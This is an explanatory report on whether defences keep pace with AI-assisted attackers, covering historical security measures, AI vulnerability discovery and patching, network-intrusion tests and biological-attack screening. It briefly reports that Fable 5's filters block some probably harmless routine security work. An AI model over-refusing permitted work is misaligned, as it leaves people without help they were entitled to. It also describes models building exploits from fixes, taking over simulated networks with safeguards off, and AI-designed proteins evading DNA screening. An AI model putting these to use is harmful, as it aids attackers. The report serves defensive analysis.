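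Spammers could easily replace most of their infrastructure. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out servers. But just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. They thought defenders could update such a blacklist faster than spammers could find new banks, which would be a rare advantage for defenders.

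Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases to identify the sellers' accounts. They complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the accounts. No law obliged the networks to do this, though the White House had helped to arrange the cooperation. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) found in *Priceless* that most of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a seller could lose more than $1 million that the bank was holding as security.

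Online sales of pirated software collapsed, at least those made by credit card, after a campaign targeted all the sellers at once and each new account they opened. A participant eventually wrote on a Russian forum that every such sales programme had closed, but two sellers survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

Online pharmacies were harder to stop. Some registered their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and others phoned new customers or demanded identity documents to catch investigators. These precautions also lost them sales, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders now went through.

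Overall, sellers moved to a different bank after 69% of the closures that followed a complaint, compared with 45% of other closures. The researchers could buy nothing more from the seller after 21% of the closures that followed a complaint, only slightly more than the 18% for other closures. Pressure on a chokepoint was therefore much more effective when it was sustained. The sellers' suppliers also adapted. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes firms that emerged to process cards for counterfeiters despite the crackdown.

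### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The US National Security Agency had secretly built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone opening a file. It encrypted the data on each machine and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

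The fix came out 59 days before the outbreak. Most of the victims used Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have installed it for free. Microsoft had stopped supporting older systems such as Windows XP, and gave the fix for those only to customers who paid for extended support. It released a free version after the attack had begun.

England's National Health Service (NHS) shows why so many organisations had not acted. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of its 236 hospital trusts, and NHS England estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The NHS's IT agency had told hospitals to install the fix in March and again in April, but it could not compel them to. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed.

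Hospitals had practical reasons to delay updates. An update can break other software, so staff have to test it first, and they may need to take machines out of use. Some scanners run a version of Windows that only the manufacturer can update. Postponing the work immediately saved hospitals money and trouble, and nothing bad happened until 12 May. Many organisations still take weeks or months to install important fixes.

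Luck played a large part in the defence against WannaCry. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it. The program turned out to stop whenever that address responded, so the outbreak slowed within hours.

Six weeks later another program, NotPetya, used the same tool against computers that still lacked the fix. It could also steal passwords from one machine and use them to take over others, including machines with the fix. An organisation that had updated 99% of its computers could therefore lose nearly all of them through one it had missed. The attackers first spread NotPetya by tampering with an update for a Ukrainian accounting program, so companies that promptly installed the update infected themselves. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

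### Reinforced cockpit doors

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got into cockpits whose doors were too flimsy to stop them. Congress soon ordered stronger ones, and American regulators gave airlines until April 2003 to install doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. The rule also applied to foreign airlines that flew to the United States, and an international standard for larger passenger aircraft followed that November. Airlines were easy to regulate because there were few of them and inspectors could ground any plane that lacked the right door.

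No hijacker has turned an airliner into a weapon since airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Passengers also stopped cooperating with hijackers, so the doors can't be the whole explanation. Those on the fourth plane hijacked that day fought back once they learned what had happened to the others. Mark Stewart and John Mueller, who study the costs and benefits of security measures, estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed marshals on flights. Both figures depend on guesses about how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

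On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the aircraft to descend into the French Alps. The cockpit recorder picked up the captain calling, knocking and then striking the door hard. All 150 people on board died.

The lock worked as designed. Crew members could enter an emergency code from outside in case both pilots passed out, but anyone in the cockpit could override it. Without the override, a hijacker could have forced a flight attendant to reveal the code and walked in. But the override also allowed a dangerous person already at the controls to keep everyone else out.

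Before the Germanwings crash, a captain had already locked out his co-pilot and crashed a Mozambican airliner in Namibia in November 2013, killing 33 people. Pilots had also crashed airliners deliberately before cockpit doors were reinforced, so a captain who can get back in may still fail to save the plane. Days after the Germanwings crash, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. They relaxed the advice the next year and let airlines judge the risk for themselves. Investigators did not call for weaker doors, which seems right, given how many people a successful hijacking can kill.

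### Missile defence and Nitze's test

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set conditions for building one. The defence had to work and to survive a direct attack on itself. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that the defender could add protection for less than the attacker would pay to overcome it. If an extra missile costs the attacker A and the interceptors needed to stop it cost the defender D, the defence passes when

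D < A.

If D is larger, the attacker can respond to every improvement by building more missiles, and the defender will run out of money first. An expensive system can still pass the test if additions to it are cheap.

The American system against long-range missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and its interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of the tests. If each has a 55% chance of success and the operators fire four at every warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.45^4, or about 4%. The system can then engage only 11 warheads, with a 37% chance that at least one gets through. Each interceptor costs roughly $75 million, so engaging one more warhead would cost about $300 million.

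An attacker can often respond to a defence for less than the defence costs. In space, where there is no air to slow it down, a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender may have to shoot at both. Decoys also undermine the calculation above, because a decoy that fools the first interceptor may fool the other three. Interceptors in orbit are even easier to criticise, because most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together could require about 16,000 orbiting interceptors. Attackers have adapted to defences in practice, as when the United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow.

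Supporters reply that the American missile defence system is meant for a small attack by North Korea, which can't afford an arms race with the United States. They also compare the price of an interceptor with the value of the city it might save. These arguments are fair for a limited system but weak for a shield against Russia or China, which can afford many more warheads.

Israel's Iron Dome shows how a defence can fail Nitze's test and still be worth having. Its interceptors cost around $50,000 each, and many of the rockets they destroy cost less than $1,000. But its radar predicts where each rocket will land, and operators ignore those headed for open ground. Israel is also far richer than the groups that fire at it and, unlike the target of a nuclear missile, can survive the occasional hit.

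### How defences fail

| Defence | Who had to adopt it | Legal mandate | How attackers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine immobilisers | Carmakers | In the EU, but not in the United States | Stole older cars or keys; later reprogrammed the electronics |
| Spam filters | Email providers | No | Sent more mail, from hijacked computers |
| Closing spammers' accounts | Card networks and banks | No | Changed banks and disguised their sales |
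| The Windows fix of March 2017 | Nearly every owner of a Windows computer | Mostly no | Attacked machines that lacked it |
| Cockpit doors | Airlines | Yes | Stopped seizing planes as weapons; a few pilots misused the lock |
| Missile defence | Governments, which build it themselves | No | Added warheads and decoys |

Immobilisers and the Windows fix both worked well where people had them, and they differed more in adoption than in technical quality. A mandate helped most when it applied to a few companies that inspectors could check. The European immobiliser mandate still worked slowly because it covered only new cars. By 2010, almost 90% of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, compared with about a third of American ones. Email providers needed no mandate because they lost customers when their filters were bad. The economic case for a mandate is strongest when a company saves money by leaving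 out a device and the harm falls mostly on other people, as happened when Hyundai and Kia left out immobilisers.

Attackers adapted to all the defences, but at very different speeds. A spammer could buy a new web address in minutes but needed days or weeks to get a new bank account, and car thieves took a decade to find a way round the immobiliser. Adaptation was slow when attackers needed rare expertise or the cooperation of someone who could refuse. AI can supply expertise, so defences that depend on attackers' ignorance are likely to fail sooner than they used to. It can't force a bank to open an account, though it can help someone deceive the bank into opening one.

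Nitze's test also explains some of the successes outside missile defence. Test purchases passed easily, since each cost tens of dollars, compared with losses that could exceed $1 million. For spam filters, the costs to the two sides were roughly equal, because extra messages cost almost nothing to send or block. The immobiliser passed against joyriders, who had no cheap way round it, but was much less effective against professionals.

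Some defences also created new ways to fail, usually by giving someone special power. The cockpit lock protected whoever was inside, and automatic updates gave software companies a way into their customers' computers. Both failed when an attacker got into the trusted position. AI agents that find and repair flaws on a company's network will need broad access to it, and an attacker who takes control of one would get the same access. Requiring a second person in the cockpit is a crude safeguard against this kind of failure, and so is requiring someone else's approval before an agent can change a critical system.

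## Can defenders fix software faster than attackers exploit it?

AI has made it fast and cheap for both attackers and defenders to find flaws in software. Repairing a flaw still takes longer than finding it, and getting the repair onto every affected computer takes even longer. The outcome therefore depends mainly on what happens after a flaw is found. A hospital scanner that nobody has updated for ten years is much more exposed than a browser that updates itself overnight.

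### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do things they shouldn't be able to, such as read another person's files or take over their computer. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. People who find a vulnerability and want it fixed usually tell the developer privately and promise to publish nothing until a deadline passes. The developer checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a fix. Most public vulnerabilities also get an entry in an international catalogue called CVE. Once the fix is released, everyone who uses the software still has to install it.

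Attackers can find and exploit a flaw before the developer knows about it, when it is called a zero-day. They can also wait for the fix, work out what it repairs, and attack people who haven't installed it. The flaw is then called an n-day.

AI helps both defenders and attackers find software flaws faster. Scores on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Attackers can get similar help without special access because anyone can now download GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

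Repair depends more on people. A model can draft a fix, but somebody who knows the program has to check that the flaw is real and the fix doesn't break anything else. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that asking a model to find a "problem" in some code takes almost no effort, but dealing with the answer takes a lot of work.

Once a fix is public, AI helps attackers more than defenders. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. It also produced eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret.

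In Epoch AI's October experiment, GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released to users, so even careful users had no update to install. The experiment doesn't show that criminals were building exploits this way, but at about $1,000 per exploit, many could afford to.

Developers will also have less time to fix flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will give them 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw for months, but Anthropic is increasingly seeing flaws that others have also found. It will also share full technical details 30 days after a fix comes out, instead of 45. The shorter timelines press developers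 to work faster, but they also expose users who are slow to install fixes sooner. The policy allows more time for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

### What defenders have in their favour

Developers can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, whereas attackers usually have to wait for the finished product. Developers also have the source code, know what each part should do, and can redesign a part that keeps going wrong. Attackers can read open-source code too, but they can't change it for everyone.

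Fuzzers, an earlier generation of automated tools, favoured defenders for these reasons. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that make it crash. Attackers can use fuzzers too, but in 2016 Google began running them continuously on important open-source projects, free of charge. By 2025 its OSS-Fuzz service had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities. The computer scientists Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk showed in 2020 that, with a given fuzzer, finding a few more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Starting early therefore helps defenders, because once they have found the easy flaws, an attacker with the same tool needs far more machines to find anything new.

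However, an attacker with a different kind of tool, such as AI, can find flaws that earlier tools missed. AI has found some that years of fuzzing did not.

Companies have also paid outsiders to report flaws since Netscape started the first bug bounty in 1995. Bounties give skilled people a legal way to earn money from what they find. But somebody has to read each report, so bounties rely on reports taking effort to write. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying bounties after a flood of worthless AI-written reports.

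DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether machines could also repair software flaws. It ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that worked without human help on widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, and wrote fixes for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

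These were impressive results for the models of 2025, but the systems worked on code that the organisers had prepared for automated testing. The contest also did not cover the later steps of persuading overworked maintainers to accept a fix and getting organisations such as hospitals to install it.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing tested the whole process on real software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave twelve large technology partners first use of Mythos Preview to defend their systems. It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with another programme for defenders into a scheme with three levels of access. Defenders outside the scheme get less help. Anthropic wanted a wide safety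 margin, so Fable 5's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, including routine security work.

Firefox is the best example of defenders using AI to fix bugs faster. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. According to Anthropic, those 14 equaled almost a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. In April, with the newer Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. Two of the bugs that AI found were 15 and 20 years old.

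Encouragingly, the models also failed to get past one of Mozilla's earlier design changes. People had previously found several ways out of the sealed compartment in which Firefox runs web pages, all using a similar trick. Mozilla had changed the design to rule out the trick altogether, rather than blocking the escapes one at a time. Its logs show that the models tried this route many times without success.

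Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that defenders finally have a chance to win "decisively". Firefox may be an unusually favourable case, because more than 100 people contributed code to the effort and the team had already built a system to weed out duplicates, test the fixes and ship them. Attackers usually have to combine several bugs to take over a computer through Firefox, and Mozilla does not claim to have found every bug.

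Results elsewhere are less impressive. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws that the company had reported to open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them (Openwall, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Although the share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

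The security company VulnCheck counts fewer repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The 217 comes from the status column of Anthropic's ledger, a public list separate from the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two and found that the dashboard's 629 also includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once a fix enters the project's code after the report, whether or not users have received it.

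VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) makes other criticisms that hold up better. The ledger contained almost 38,000 findings in November, most of which had not reached a maintainer. The number marked as duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600 in under two months. VulnCheck had warned that this would happen, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. The delay does little harm if that person is another defender, but an attacker could find the flaw just as easily.

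Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check the findings. In response, it offers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports straight from the model to projects that ask for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with their serious reports. That is sensible, since more reports would only hurt a project that already has too many to handle, but it leaves out the projects in the most trouble.

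The critics have interests of their own, since VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and KIberblick, a German website, runs a small scanning service. People check every finding before KIberblick reports it, and 80% of its 120 reports have led to a fix. Careful checking may explain much of the difference, but so may the choice of only 15 projects. Anthropic's ledger also omits some of Glasswing's work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them there.

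### How many flaws do attackers use?

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply. VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, and one of its researchers attributes most of the increase to AI (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Microsoft issued about 100 security advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October (Hinton, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, 2026). Google's researchers see the same trend (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

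The three counts agree that disclosures have roughly doubled, but they differ on how many flaws attackers use.

| Count | Flaws disclosed | Flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 by 13 November, more than twice the 2025 total | About 1.4%, a stable share |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to the US government's list up 37% |
| Google | 5,045 in January; 10,740 in August | 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025 |

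The share of flaws that VulnCheck counts as exploited has held steady at 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. By Google's much stricter count, the monthly rate of exploitation is about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Attackers are therefore exploiting more flaws than before, although defenders are finding new ones even faster.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that AI found for defenders. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two. Developers may have fixed the others in time, or the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers. Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code.

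Microsoft's October figures included only one flaw that attackers were exploiting before the fix came out. The figures don't count later attacks, and Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to n-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for zero-days, which fits the experiments on Firefox. But Google has also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented.

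AI also gives attackers a lot of useless code. VulnCheck's researchers review exploit code posted online, and Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fakes now commonly appear soon after a prominent flaw becomes public. The researchers most often reject a posting because it contains no exploit.

Exploitation may have lagged behind discovery because attackers already had more vulnerabilities than they could use. Breaking into a company, finding its valuable data and demanding a ransom takes skilled people, who are in short supply. If that shortage is what limits attackers, another 50,000 vulnerabilities would make little difference to them, but an AI that could carry out those steps would help them much more.

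### Can AI attack a whole network?

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published its best evidence yet that AI can take over a well-defended network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, has strong security and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. In April the institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, in which the network was small and weakly defended.

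GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute put the median cost at $168.

The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer would have had much more trouble. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas in a well-run company, staff or software might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off its access.

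These conditions make the test weaker evidence about a bank with a round-the-clock security team. They matter less for a small company, where nobody watches the network at night and security is usually weaker than Zero Energy's. As for the safeguards, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by six to seven months. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model this capable by about mid-2027 and remove any safeguards it has.

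The models are less reliable outside simulations. The security company Irregular tests them on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the institute's networks, told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The advice is sound, but organisations with the weakest defences are the least likely to follow it.

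### Why some organisations lag

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

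Neglecting security can be rational. A company gets no visible return on its security budget if nobody attacks it, and if it is breached, it rarely has to pay for the harm to its customers. Until recently, attackers ignored most companies with weak security because attacking them wasn't worth the time.

An invented example shows how AI could change that. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of success and would earn the attacker $20,000. The expected return is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000. If a skilled person's time costs $3,000 per attempt, the attacker loses money and the company is safe without doing anything. If an AI can make the same attempt for $170, the company becomes a profitable target, even though its security hasn't changed.

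Murphy and Stone add that AI lets less skilled people launch attacks and makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a gang by its habits, such as the code it reuses or the hours it works. An AI agent can write new code each time and work at any hour, so the threat of arrest may deter attackers less.

Even large companies can have poor security. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff installed the fix within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An internal audit had warned years earlier that the company had no accurate list of its systems, but managers had not acted on it.

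Hospitals and utilities have further difficulties because a scanner or turbine controller can stay in service for decades, long after the maker of its software has stopped supporting it, and a faulty update could hurt a patient or cut off the power. Small organisations may have nobody whose job includes security.

Saxe is much more optimistic about defence. Defenders have numbers and computing power on their side, and he thinks they also have the stronger motive to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing. A skilled team can already break into any organisation with traditional methods, so AI adds little to what it can do. He wants defenders to use AI to fix the neglected problems behind most breaches, such as outdated software, missing two-factor authentication, accounts with too many privileges, and networks with no internal barriers.

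This is a good list, and AI could help with all of it. An AI agent could have found the server that Equifax forgot. But Saxe's argument about skilled teams weakens the case for optimism. If such teams can already break in anywhere, most organisations have been safe only because the teams are rare, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to end that shortage. The argument about motives is also weaker than it seems, because a company that has never been attacked doesn't feel that it is losing, even if defenders as a group are. Equifax ignored even a written warning.

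Events so far fall between the two predictions. More than a year after Murphy and Stone forecast a dramatic increase in attacks, the number of exploited flaws has grown substantially but not catastrophically. Saxe's article came out five months before the Zero Energy results, when it was easier to say that AI mostly improved familiar tactics. He is probably right about organisations that will use the new tools, but Murphy and Stone are probably right about the rest.

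### New software

Defenders can fix new software faster than attackers can exploit it, if developers make the effort. Developers can have AI search every change for vulnerabilities before anyone else sees it, as Mozilla plans to do for Firefox. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, expects this practice to make code harder to exploit than ever, but warns of a dangerous period until then.

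Developers can also rule out whole categories of flaw. In older languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't. Such errors have caused about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in large products such as Google's Chrome browser. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent almost all of them automatically. Google began writing much of Android's new code in these languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025.

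Google left most of Android's old code alone. This worked because most of the flaws people find are in recent code, while older code has had years of testing. The 20-year-old bug in Firefox suggests that old code has more flaws than it seemed to, so developers may have to rewrite more of it than Google did. AI could make that affordable by translating the old code.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Engineers specify what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers verified in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, whereas a browser has tens of millions. AI should greatly reduce this work, because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. But a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify,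 and it doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

AI also increases the amount of new software. People who can't program now use AI to build applications, and many will never run a security check, so they won't benefit from being able to search for flaws before attackers do.

### Maintained software

Defenders can probably stay ahead of attackers on software that has a well-staffed team and automatic updates, except during the short period between publishing a fix and installing it. Firefox's team increased its output of fixes more than tenfold in a few months. Automatic updates deliver each fix to most users without requiring them to decide anything, which removes the delay that let WannaCry spread.

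Closing the remaining gap would require changes in how developers work. Mozilla could keep security fixes out of public view until the update is ready, but that conflicts with the practice of developing open-source software in public. It could instead ship updates more often, but that leaves less time for testing. Faster automatic updates would also spread a malicious update, like the one that delivered NotPetya, more quickly.

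Much important software depends on a few volunteers, who cannot fix hundreds of bugs a month, however good the reports are. These projects need people and money more than they need more bug reports. Exhausted maintainers are also vulnerable to attackers who offer to help. In 2024 a developer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years making useful contributions and winning the trust of the tool's overworked maintainer.

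Small organisations can benefit from a large company's security team by using its hosted services. A dental practice that keeps its email and files with a big provider doesn't have to install fixes on a server of its own, but it still has to secure its passwords and its X-ray machine.

### Legacy systems

Defenders will not fix legacy systems faster than attackers can exploit them. Some have no developer left to write a fix, and others can't be taken out of service long enough to install one. When AI finds more flaws in these systems, they become less safe, because attackers can also read the reports of those flaws. Their owners have to assume that an attacker can break in, and limit the damage a break-in can cause.

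Network segmentation divides a network into parts with guarded connections between them. It can protect the other parts even if one cannot be made secure. In a DARPA project, researchers put verified software on an unmanned helicopter and let professional hackers start from inside one of its less critical systems. The hackers could not reach the flight controls.

Most barriers between networks are weaker than that, and an organisation can keep running only if its people trust them. Colonial Pipeline carried almost half of the fuel for the US East Coast. In 2021 a ransomware gang got into its office network through an old account that needed only a password. The company could not be sure how far the gang had got, so it shut the pipeline down for five days. The Zero Energy results also suggest that good barriers will not stop the best AI models for long if nobody is watching. Such barriers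 can still give someone time to notice the attack.

A hospital could put its old scanners on a separate network that accepts connections only from the few computers that need the images. An intruder with a receptionist's password would have no direct route to the scanners, and one who took over a scanner would have no direct route to the patient records. The manufacturer wouldn't have to fix anything. But somebody at the hospital would need to know which machines it owns and what each one connects to. Equifax didn't know this about its own machines, even though it had a full IT department.

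## Can screening and public health measures stop AI-assisted biological attacks?

A biological attacker needs living material, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders more places to intervene than they have against hacking. But a contagious pathogen copies itself, so one successful attack could kill millions of people, and defenders have no equivalent of a software update to undo it.

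### What AI adds

Language models can answer hard questions about laboratory work better than most specialists. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields. But a good answer helps only someone who can act on it, and several trials have tested whether novices can.

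In the first trials, participants planned an attack on paper. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found that teams with a language model wrote plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. A year later Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Opus 4. According to its safety report for the model, participants who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

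Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. Together the tasks model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

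AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

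In the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, which partly explains this result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could make success more or less likely. Participants had a stocked laboratory, which a terrorist would have to set up, but they could work for only four hours a day, and four in ten AI users never showed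 the model a picture of their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, paid for part of the trial, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which left little room to pick a convenient result.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the newest models, which are now more than a year ahead of the ones they tested. The need for hands-on skill was the main obstacle in the trial. Automated laboratories that run experiments for customers could remove much of that obstacle, and they would then need to check their customers as DNA suppliers do.

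AI developers act as if the risk is higher than the trial found. Several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The companies rate their own models, and because the ratings are precautionary, they don't show that any novice has succeeded.

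Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices. In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working virus genomes written by an AI model. The viruses infect only bacteria, but the result suggests that future threats may not closely resemble anything on a list of known pathogens.

### How suppliers screen orders

A laboratory that needs a particular gene usually orders it from a company that makes the DNA and ships it. Suppliers that screen orders first check that the customer exists, works where they claim to, and has a plausible use for the material. They then use software to compare the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

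If the software finds a match, a trained person reviews the order. This step matters because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, and a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a piece of a pathogen. The reviewer can ask for evidence, such as a permit. If the evidence is unconvincing, the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the authorities.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the late 2000s (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). In 2006, a supplier had sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. Leading suppliers set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common standards, partly so that a customer refused by one supplier couldn't simply try another. By 2024, most big suppliers screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.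 In a 2023 red-team test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped researchers fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

AI could also defeat the screening software. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose proteins with a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, tested this risk in a study published in Science in October 2025. They used freely available tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs. One program flagged only 23% of the variants.

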